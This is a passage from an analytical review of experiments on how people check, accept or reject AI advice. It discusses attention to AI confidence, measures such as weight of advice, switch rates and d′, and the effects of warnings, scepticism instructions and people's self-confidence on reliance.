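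The participants also only imagined that the labels came from an AI, which Peters and colleagues assumed would matter little for attention. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) suggests that the stated source can affect where people look. In its eye-tracking experiment, participants looked at the source label for less time when it read "AI" than when it read "Human". This doesn't contradict the assumption, because the result concerns the label itself and not errors in the information. But it is a reason to repeat Peters and colleagues' experiment with people who believe that the labels come from an AI.

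### Time and effort at different levels of AI confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied checking when people had more than a moment to do it. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged whether 30 statements from a database built from Wikipedia text and tables were true. For each statement, participants saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and then calibrated against the correct answers. They could also follow a link to a Google search or use any other source. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities improved their chances of winning another $20 in a lottery.

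Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and said they used outside sources for 64% of the statements. They took about 40% less time when the AI gave a 100% probability that the statement was true than when it gave 50%. They also searched less as the AI's probability moved away from 50%.

Part of that gap may arise because statements that are easy for an AI may also be easy for people. In a second stage with 2,000 other participants, Agarwal and colleagues hid the AI's probability for some statements. Without it, people correctly judged 74% of the statements to which the AI had given a probability of at least 68%, but only 64% of those to which it had given between 40% and 68%. They might therefore have spent less time on the first group even without advice.

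Comparing people's effort with and without the AI's figure, for statements in the same range, largely removes this problem. The table shows the change in effort when participants could see the figure.

| Change in effort | AI's figure below 25% | AI's figure from 25% to 75% | AI's figure above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per statement | −4.4 seconds | −1.0 second | −7.0 seconds |
| Use of outside sources | −7.4 points | −2.9 points | −10.6 points |
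| Clicks on the search link | −3.9 points | −1.9 points | −8.0 points |

Confident AI figures, whether they pointed to "false" or to "true", reduced effort much more than uncertain ones. Uncertain figures did not increase effort. With them, the change in time was too small to distinguish from zero, and people consulted outside sources slightly less often than they did without any AI. People put more effort into uncertain outputs than confident ones because they cut back on the confident ones. Without a group that saw no AI figure, an experimenter could easily mistake this difference for extra scrutiny prompted by the AI's uncertainty.

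Putting in less effort only modestly reduced what people found out for themselves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own information. Seeing the AI's figure lowered that rate by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated below 25%, and made almost no difference in the other two ranges.

Participants' effort was most useful when the AI was unsure. When the AI's figure was 50%, they classified 62% of the statements correctly, whereas following the AI would have been no better than chance. When the figure was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI than by combining its figure with their own view. They checked confident outputs less but still overruled them too often. Overall, participants with AI advice classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved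 by always copying it.

People have fewer uncertain statements to work on with newer models than with GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people would outperform GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that could search the web, in the ranges containing 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. If so, a person who concentrated on uncertain outputs could now skip most statements.

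*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence reduced participants' trust in the system and their agreement with it, and made them take longer to reach a diagnosis. They may have used the extra time to examine the case more thoroughly, or they may have lost confidence in the advice and hesitated without looking at anything new.

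### Looking at the AI's answer or at the evidence

Attending to an AI's answer can leave people with less attention for the material needed to check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, a certainty figure and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, then indicated which information had influenced them.

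In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people only whether a claim was true, and participants tended to read the evidence and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore asked whether people would use the AI's prediction, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

Even then, participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the AI's explanation in 52%, its verdict in 41%, its certainty figure in 31% and their own knowledge in 20%. Warren and colleagues report that participants used the evidence most often regardless of the AI's certainty.

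Certainty had a clearer effect on the decision. Participants used the AI's prediction 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. Otherwise, they chose to do more research. They may have chosen research more often for low-certainty predictions because they wanted to examine them more closely, or because they had already concluded that the AI was wrong.

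Participants also rated the explanations as more useful when the AI was more certain (5.2 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale). People may pay more attention to an AI's reasoning when the AI is confident, but read the evidence either way. "Attending to the output" would then be too broad a description, since someone who distrusts a verdict may skip the AI's explanation and spend all their time on the documents behind it. Participants with less trust in the AI did report using the evidence more often and the explanations less often, although both relationships were fairly weak.

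The experiment could not easily have detected whether people read more evidence when the AI was less certain. Warren and colleagues give no separate percentages for the sources people used at each level of certainty. Document opening also had little room to increase, since about two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three people never opened any. Each level of certainty covered only four claims, so one unusual claim could have noticeably affected the results. The low certainty figures were also hard to interpret. Participants saw one verdict of "False" with 31% certainty, which they could reasonably have taken to mean that the claim was probably true.

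Fuller explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents. Among those whose written explanation only restated the verdict and certainty, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with fuller explanations. Some people may have found enough in the explanation, or in one document, to decide.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar change in attention in a different task, using eye tracking with 16 participants. They received AI advice about a shift plan, with or without explanations. With explanations, their gaze was more concentrated on the panel containing the advice and less on the schedule, where they would find any clash between shifts that was missing from the advice. Time spent looking at the AI's output is therefore a poor measure of scrutiny unless the experimenter also records time spent on the evidence.

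Uncertainty may also affect how people's eyes move, not only how long they look. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between pairs of AI-generated images. They looked longer at the image they eventually chose, but switched between the two more often when they had low confidence in their choice. The task measured preference and gave people no AI advice to accept or reject, but the result suggests that doubt can lead people to compare things repeatedly. In the flicker experiment, someone who kept comparing both figures could have an average attentional weight close to 0.5, even if doubt made them work harder.

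### Finding the uncertain parts of a long answer

In these experiments, each item had one label, verdict or probability. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, so anyone who wants to start by checking the doubtful ones has to find them. In the interviews and observations reported in *U-Lens* (2026), people located uncertainty in anything from part of a sentence to a whole paragraph. They looked for cues in the text, compared the text with what they already knew, and drew on their beliefs about where language models tend to make mistakes.

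These methods can fail when readers don't know the subject, because a false statement may not stand out if it doesn't conflict with anything they know. Some participants who lacked background knowledge became unsure about the text in general, which gave them little help in deciding what to verify first. Participants also said it was hard to judge whether a particular piece of information should count as uncertain. Readers with these difficulties would find it hard to follow advice to concentrate on uncertain outputs.

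Software can mark the uncertain parts of an AI output for readers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a display that shades words red according to the probabilities the language model assigned while writing them, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. Models often build a word from several fragments, called tokens, so the software takes the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% would receive a combined probability of about 71%, giving an uncertainty score of 29%. Readers can set a threshold so that only the most uncertain words stand out.

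Highlighting words to which a model assigned a low probability can direct attention well only if those words are more likely to be wrong. A word may have a low probability because the model could have used several equally good synonyms. If the model has learned a wrong date, it may assign that date a high probability. A reader who trusted the highlighting could spend time checking a harmless adjective and miss the false date.

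## Measuring whether people follow correct and incorrect advice

Someone who studies an AI's output closely may still accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Researchers measure how people use advice by comparing people's final answers with the advice and, where possible, with answers they gave without it. They summarise the comparison in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same behaviour.

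### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice. This is how far a person moved towards the advice, as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance that a photograph is fake. The AI puts the chance at 90%, and the person revises their answer to 60%. They have moved 20 of a possible 50 points, so the weight of advice is 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. (In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.4 into 2.5.)

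The measure is misleading when the first answer is already close to the advice. A person who moves from 88% to 89% after seeing 90% scores 0.5, although they have hardly changed their mind. If they started at 90%, the formula divides by zero and gives no score, even if the AI's agreement made them much more confident. A group average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved halfway to the AI's answer, or half the group may have ignored it while the other half copied it. The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so people can get a high score by following either good or bad advice.

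### Acceptance and switching

When a question has only two possible answers, such as "real" and "fake", people cannot move partway toward the advice. The simplest measure is then the acceptance rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. But this rate includes matching answers that people would have given even without it.

Suppose a person working alone would classify 70 of 100 photographs correctly, the AI classifies 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 56 photographs and both are wrong about six, so they agree on 62. The person would have an acceptance rate of 62% even without looking at the AI's labels.

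The switch rate excludes this agreement by counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. It is the share of those cases in which the person ended up with the AI's answer. The example has 38 such cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them and the person in 14. If the person changes to the AI's answer in 19 of the 38, the switch rate is 50%.

But that same 50% can go with very different results. If 12 of the 19 switches are to correct labels and seven are to incorrect ones, the person finishes with 75 right answers. If all 19 are to correct labels, they finish with 89. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes* similarly notes that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and people accept its advice two thirds of the time, their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Researchers therefore need to calculate both rates separately for correct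 and incorrect advice.

Even separate switch rates can mislead, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Imagine someone who ignores the labels and has a fresh 70% chance of being right each time they see a photograph. They would correct 70% of their initial mistakes, so they would seem to switch to correct advice 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, they would seem to switch to incorrect advice 30% of the time. This would make them look good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, even though they ignored all of it. Real people are more consistent than this, but they will still make some switches that they would have made without advice. Asking for the first answer immediately before showing the advice reduces the problem, although people may then stick to that answer because they have just committed to it.

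### The sensitivity measure d′

A person's ability to tell fakes from real photographs is different from their general readiness to answer "fake". Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The hit rate is the share of fakes that the person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real photographs that they call fake. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

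d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A person who calls 80% of the fakes and 30% of the real photographs fake has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. A more suspicious person might call 90% of the fakes and 47% of the real photographs fake. Their d′ is about the same, but with equal numbers of fakes and real photographs, they would be right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the first person. Pure guessing gives a d′ of 0.

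A rise in d′ after advice shows that people's answers improved, but the improvement may come from copying the AI. If an AI correctly labels 90% of fakes and 90% of real photographs, someone who copies every label will have a d′ of 2.56, even if they cannot recognise any of the wrong ones.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use d′ to measure how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When advice contradicts people, the hit rate is how often they follow it if it is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow it if it is incorrect. The researchers also calculate a bias, c, which is positive when people tend to reject advice whether or not it is correct.

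Berger and colleagues applied this to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. At these rates, the person with the 100 photographs would get about 75 right, five fewer than by copying every label.

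### How 131 people responded to right and wrong labels

Peters and Scharlau's participants classified items alone in one session, then classified the same items with labels in a second. Some participants judged whether images were real or fake, while others sorted abstract figures by colour, curvature and proportions. Over the whole second session, 80% of the labels were correct, but their accuracy fell from 90% to 45% before recovering.

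The table combines both tasks. The first row shows the share of labels that matched the answers participants had given alone, which can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Correct labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the participant's answer alone | 66% | 33% |
| Matched the participant's answer with the label visible (acceptance rate) | 86% | 45% |
| Participant changed to the label after disagreeing alone (switch rate) | 74% | 35% |
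| Average d′ with the label visible | 2.46 | 0.28 |

Participants accepted 45% of the incorrect labels, but this overstates how often the AI misled them, because in almost half of those cases they had given the same wrong answer in the first session, when they worked alone. Compared with that session, incorrect labels lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points and correct labels raised it by 19. Because correct labels were four times as common, overall accuracy rose from 66% to 79% with advice, and average d′ rose from 0.95 to 1.83.

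Participants' final accuracy was almost exactly that of the labels, so on average they would have done about as well by copying every label. They rejected more than half of the incorrect labels but also 14% of the correct ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Participants probably changed some answers between sessions for reasons unrelated to the labels. When an incorrect label matched a participant's earlier wrong answer, the participant still switched to the correct answer a third of the time. Similar changes may account for part of the 35% rate of switching to incorrect labels.

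Over-reliance rates also depend heavily on which cases are in the denominator. Peters and Scharlau's participants gave up a correct answer for an incorrect label 1,325 times. That is 35% of the cases in which an incorrect label contradicted a correct answer, 12% of all disagreements and 7% of all initially correct answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports an over-reliance rate of only 1.7%, but as a share of all initially correct answers, so it should be compared with the 7%.

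### Two inconsistencies in the article

Peters and Scharlau's article gives two contradictory sets of switch rates. In the table that covers all participants, the "yes" and "no" columns are reversed, so people appear to have switched to incorrect advice 65% of the time and to correct advice 26% of the time. A later table, which divides the same data by the instructions participants received, gives 35% for incorrect advice and 74% for correct advice.

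The other counts show that the later table is right. Participants accepted 19,288 correct labels, but only 14,969 of the correct labels had matched their answers in the first session. So at least 4,319 acceptances must have been switches, but the reversed table allows only 1,958.

The article is also inconsistent about trust. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the second session. Peters and Scharlau report in the abstract that trust rose and distrust fell after the AI got worse, but they report the opposite in the results, discussion and conclusion. Their regression estimate for trust is positive (0.17) in a comparison of the rating made just after the worst labels with the two earlier ratings. With the weights they list, a positive estimate would normally mean that trust had risen, but they interpret it as a fall. Reverse-coded ratings could explain this. A fall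 is more plausible and fits the rest of their argument, but it would be worth checking the plotted averages or the public data before citing the direction.

Differences between participants are easier to interpret. Those who reported more trust gained more from correct labels (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from incorrect ones (−0.39), which suggests that people with more trust followed advice more, whether or not it was correct. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a similar pattern in face matching with a scripted aid. On the trials chosen for the aid's errors, accuracy fell from 78% without the aid's decision to 53% with it among participants who trusted the aid, and from 79% to 67% among those who did not. However, each participant saw the aid make only two errors, and only 30 people were in the group that did not trust it.

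### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether encouraging distrust would help people reject incorrect labels. They told everyone that the AI was good but fallible. They also told one group that some errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the other errors. They instructed this group to use the AI's labels but to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them.

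The instruction did not help. Average d′ improved by 0.85 in the sceptical group (95% interval 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 in the other group (0.82 to 0.95). Sceptical participants accepted slightly fewer incorrect labels (44% against 46%), but also slightly fewer correct ones. Correct labels raised their d′ by 0.13 less than the other group's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Incorrect labels lowered it by 0.07 less, which could easily be due to chance.

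If the instruction had any effect, it made people a little more reluctant to accept any label, and most of the labels were right. The results also varied between versions of the experiment. The instruction seemed to help when people classified the abstract figures in the laboratory, but to do harm when others did the same task online.

Seeing the AI make more errors had no lasting effect on d′ either. Average d′ was about 2.0 before the AI got worse, fell to 1.3 or 1.4 while the AI was making more errors, and returned to about 2.0 afterwards. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to become better at rejecting wrong labels after seeing many of them.

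### Warnings about a systematic mistake

Warnings worked better in the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants pretended to be clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A mock-up AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly (83.3%). All ten errors were on samples with the same mixture of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

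In the first experiment, with 175 students, Vicente and Matute told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, they warned more generally that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Phase | Warned | Not warned | Never had AI advice |
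|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI on | 13% | 29% | – |
| 1 | AI off | 7% | 19% | – |
| 2 | AI on | 17% | 30% | – |
| 2 | AI off | 14% | 28% | – |
| 3 | AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| 3 | AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the first, the difference between the two groups was statistically reliable only in the second half of the phase with AI advice. In the third, the difference while the AI gave advice was small enough to be due to chance, and both groups made many more errors than people who had worked alone.

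People also repeated the AI's mistake after its advice stopped, as Vicente and Matute had found in earlier work, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In the third experiment, unwarned participants made significantly more of these errors at this stage than people who had never had advice, but warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

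A third group in the first experiment learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is equivalent to "20% wrong". This group misclassified 20% of the critical samples while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant either.

### Why one warning may work and another fail

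In all three of their experiments, Vicente and Matute told the unwarned participants nothing about errors, whereas Peters and Scharlau told even their control group that the AI could make mistakes. Telling people that an AI can make mistakes may help, while further encouraging them to be sceptical may add little.

Task difficulty is another likely reason. People working alone rarely misjudged the tissue samples, so if a warning made them look again, they would usually notice the AI's mistake. Peters and Scharlau's participants were right only 66% of the time alone, so a second look may often not have helped them. The advice to use their intuition could even have misled them. Peters and Scharlau mention research in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones.

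The AI in Vicente and Matute's study always failed on the same mixture of cells, so a wary participant could learn when to be careful, whereas the errors in Peters and Scharlau's study were random.

The effect of scepticism on a participant's score also depends on which items are counted. Vicente and Matute's main measure covers only the samples that the AI got wrong, where rejecting the advice was always correct. Scepticism caused almost no errors on the other samples, because participants could classify most of them easily whatever the label. Peters and Scharlau's overall measure includes many difficult items with correct labels, so a sceptical participant could reject correct advice and get the item wrong.

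Keeping a warning in view may also help. Both pairs of researchers gave their warnings before the task began, but Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which disclaimers that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give the same warning with easy and hard items, and with random and systematic errors. The gap to explain may be modest, though, since Vicente and Matute's third experiment found little benefit while people were using the AI.

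### Whether reliance can be perfectly appropriate

Many researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. In a two-choice task, such as judging whether a photograph is real or fake, someone who knows that the label "fake" is wrong also knows that the photograph is real. A person who could always tell whether the advice was correct would therefore not need it, except perhaps to save time.

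In the example with 100 photographs, a person who resolved every disagreement correctly would still get 94 right. To get the other six right, they would have to recognise that the AI's label and their own matching answer were both wrong.

Some outcomes are also impossible to predict from the available information. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications that an AI labels "unlikely to default". One borrower repays and the other doesn't. By the usual definition, the lender should have accepted one label and rejected the other, although nothing distinguished the two cases. The paper instead proposes judging people by their strategy. Under this definition, they rely on the AI appropriately if they follow it when they should expect it to do better than they would. This is close to the rational benchmark that Guo and colleagues use.

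The argument that perfect reliance makes advice unnecessary is weaker when there are many possible answers, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *In Search of Verifiability* describes a maze in which the AI highlights a route to the exit. Finding the route may take a long time, but anyone can quickly see whether the highlighted one runs into a wall. A person could therefore recognise a correct route they couldn't have found themselves. However, a blocked route doesn't prove that the maze has no other way out.

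Even people who can always tell when AI advice is correct may gain little from it. In another of the paper's examples, two people sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both always recognize when it is right and otherwise rely on themselves. With the AI, one improves from 80% accuracy to 82%, and the other from 50% to 55%. Their reliance is nearly perfect by the usual definition, but the advice adds little because it is so rarely correct.

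Advice can still help people who have only partial cues about whether it is correct. Suppose the person with the 100 photographs can tell correct advice from incorrect advice with a d′ of 1 and has no general bias for or against it. They would follow about 69% of the correct labels that contradict them and 31% of the incorrect ones. They would get about 82 answers right, compared with 70 alone and 80 by copying the AI. If they favoured the AI somewhat more, they could reach 83.

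People do seem to have some cues of this kind. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations much lower trust ratings than correct ones, even before they learned which were which. Peters and colleagues likewise describe the goal as both noticing errors and developing a sense of when to expect them, and a person can have that sense without knowing the right answer.

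Weak cues may not be worth much deliberation. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) points out that considering advice and then rejecting it leaves a person less time to solve the problem. In its model, people generally do best by routinely accepting the aid's advice.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI answer separately, so that nobody has to judge advice. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer decides between them. In simulations with the ten datasets, this was on average about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly. But the second person also rejected the AI's answer less often when it was wrong, in 47% of cases instead of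 80%. The procedure was more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than not. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

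## The person's confidence in their own judgement

In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people who were less confident in their own answer were more likely to adopt the AI's when the two disagreed. Participants who had rated their confidence at the lowest level adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements, compared with 35.9% at the highest level.

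### Less confident people take more advice

The participants had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42% (95% interval 25% to 55%), after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right.

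This result comes from a small sample of 206 disagreements among 27 people, all master's students with a background in science or engineering. That is about eight disagreements per person and an average of 41 at each level of confidence. Cohen and colleagues ran the analysis after the fact and call it exploratory.

The result also doesn't show that confident participants were right to stand firm. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants were correct only 37% of the time, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a confidence rating isn't a probability.

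*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample and a very different task. The researchers asked 200 American adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each task, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information on seven-point scales. They could then press a button to see a plan that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4.

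Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-confidence cut the odds of asking to about a fifth, while the same increase in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about five.

In this task, self-confidence mainly affected whether people consulted the AI, and had much less to do with how closely they followed its plan. Colombatto and colleagues scored the similarity between the AI's text and the participant's from 0 to 1, and an increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the score by only 0.03. More than half of the plans people wrote after asking for advice scored above 0.8.

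### When deferring while unsure works

How well it works to take advice when unsure depends on whether people feel unsure when they are likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 80% of sharp photographs and 80% of blurred ones. Three people each use it on 50 sharp photographs and 50 blurred ones. They keep their own answer when they are more than 80% sure, and otherwise take the AI's. Working alone, each would get 75 of the 100 right.

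| User | Sharp photographs | Blurred photographs | Defers on | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% sure, 90% right | 60% sure, 60% right | Blurred | 85 |
| Overconfident | 99% sure, 90% right | 85% sure, 60% right | None | 75 |
| Uninformative confidence | 90% sure, 75% right | 60% sure, 75% right | Blurred | 77.5 |

The well-calibrated user gets 45 sharp photographs right alone and 40 blurred ones right by copying the AI, for a total of 85. The overconfident user has the same skill but never feels unsure enough to defer, so the AI makes no difference to their score. They would get 80 right by copying every AI label. But they still feel more confident about the photographs they are more likely to get right, so if feedback taught them that they are right only six times in ten when they feel 85% sure, they could reach 85 too.

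The third user's confidence doesn't discriminate at all, so feedback of this kind wouldn't help, and they would do better to copy every label.

Deferring only when unsure therefore beats always deferring if people are right more often than the AI when they feel sure, and it beats never deferring if the AI is right more often than they are when they feel unsure. The second condition can fail even for people who know very well when they are likely to be wrong, because the AI may often be wrong on the same items. If it were right about only 60% of the blurred photographs, the well-calibrated user would gain nothing by deferring on them. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) found that the distorted pictures that gave people low confidence were also ones that their AI often got wrong.

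Some evidence suggests that people with better self-knowledge gain more from AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. On average, the AI raised their accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who scored one standard deviation better on calibration gained 0.49 percentage points more, about as much as the average gain. This is an association, and better-calibrated radiologists may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

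Martin's measure of calibration is also coarse. It compares a radiologist's average confidence with their average accuracy, so the third user in the table would get a perfect score, since both averages are 75%. A stricter measure, which compares confidence with accuracy within ten bands, was more weakly associated with the gain from AI (0.36 points), and this association could easily be due to chance.

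*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an attempt to improve people's calibration directly. When they disagreed with the AI, participants who received this help more often followed whichever party was more confident. Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, while participants without the help did not beat the AI. However, the helped group's initial answers were already 78% correct, so at least part of their advantage came from better answers of their own.

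### People who overrate themselves

The overconfident user in the table under-relies on the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reported the same pattern among 249 people who answered difficult multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice that was right on four out of six questions, and could then change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

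He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own competence led people to reject AI advice they needed. In their study, participants who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among those who estimated it correctly. Those who overestimated also got fewer questions right (45% against 61%).

Participants estimated their score after using the advice, so rejecting it could have caused the overestimation rather than resulted from it. For example, suppose two people both believe they got four questions right. If one accepted two correct suggestions and scored four, while the other rejected them and scored two, the second person would count as an overestimator only because they rejected the advice. Asking people to rate their ability before they saw any advice would be a cleaner test.

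He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial with four practice questions, which showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among participants who had misjudged their score, the average error in estimating it fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial. But the accuracy of those who had overestimated their score rose only from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of those who had underestimated it fell from 73% to 55%.

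He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But luck could explain much of the change in both groups. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often been lucky, and people who overestimate it have often been unlucky, so both groups would tend to move towards the average on the next six questions even without the tutorial.

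### Answering before seeing the advice

People need to form their own view before they can use their confidence in it to decide whether to defer to an AI. One way to ensure this is to have them answer first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version of this with 86 people, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each participant judged 40 pairs without the AI, 40 with its prediction visible from the start, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer.

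The published percentages imply that when people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, they disagreed with it on 154 of every 1,000 pairs. The AI was right on 98 of these, and people switched to its answer on 58. People were right on the other 56 and switched on only nine. Their accuracy rose from about 88% to 93% after they saw the prediction. When people saw the prediction from the start, their accuracy was about 92%, and the difference between 92% and 93% was small enough to be due to chance.

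When people answered first, they ended up sharing the AI's mistake on 28 pairs in 1,000, compared with 21 when the advice was visible from the start. On 19 of the 28, their first answer already matched the AI's mistake, so no advice appeared and nothing alerted them to the error. They accepted wrong advice on the other nine, and comparing only those with the 21 would make answering first look protective. Some of the 21 were probably also mistakes that people would have made alone. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions per condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance either way.

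Kokje and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their final answer after a disagreement. People were surer when they had rejected wrong advice than when they had accepted good advice. Those who switched to a correct answer were no surer than people who had made an error, so low confidence after a switch often doesn't mean that the switch was a mistake.

In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could choose to see the AI's prediction. They did so for 27% of the pairs, and agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically. This is probably because they asked when they were unsure, as Colombatto and colleagues' participants did, although Kokje and colleagues did not measure confidence in this experiment. People missed correct predictions when they didn't ask, and their overall accuracy was again no different from when the advice was always visible.

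People can see advice first without over-relying on it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had 132 people sort distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as "dog" and "truck", with the AI's suggestions beside each picture from the start. Even when participants reported low confidence, they were considerably more accurate than they would have been by copying the AI. They knew the objects well and saw the correct answer after every trial, which gave them a good chance to learn when to trust themselves. However, they rated their confidence with the AI's suggestions on the screen, so the ratings partly reflect the advice.

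### How advice changes self-confidence

Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether advice itself changes confidence. They randomly assigned 300 people to plan the middle two of four events with or without the AI's plan. They conclude that receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves.

There is good evidence that the advice raised people's confidence in the AI, which ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in the group with advice. The evidence that it affected self-confidence is much weaker. The two groups did not differ on average, but self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly with advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79). If the ratings were standardised as in the first experiment, people who began with low self-confidence finished slightly higher with advice than without it,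 and people who began with high self-confidence finished slightly lower.

Colombatto and colleagues removed some important steps from the AI's plans. People who saw these plans included 18% of the removed steps in their own, while people who worked without advice included 25%. In both groups, more self-confident people included more of the removed steps, so self-confidence did track performance to some extent in this task.

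The change in confidence did not carry over to the last event, which everyone planned alone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) did find a lasting effect in *As Confidence Aligns*. Their 270 participants predicted people's incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, then 40 more alone. Participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. The effect was weaker for people who learned after each case whether they had been right.

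Such a shift changes how sure people feel without making them any better at the task, so it can worsen or improve their calibration, depending on how sure they were to begin with. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an improvement. In this experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were near-certain, with a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%.

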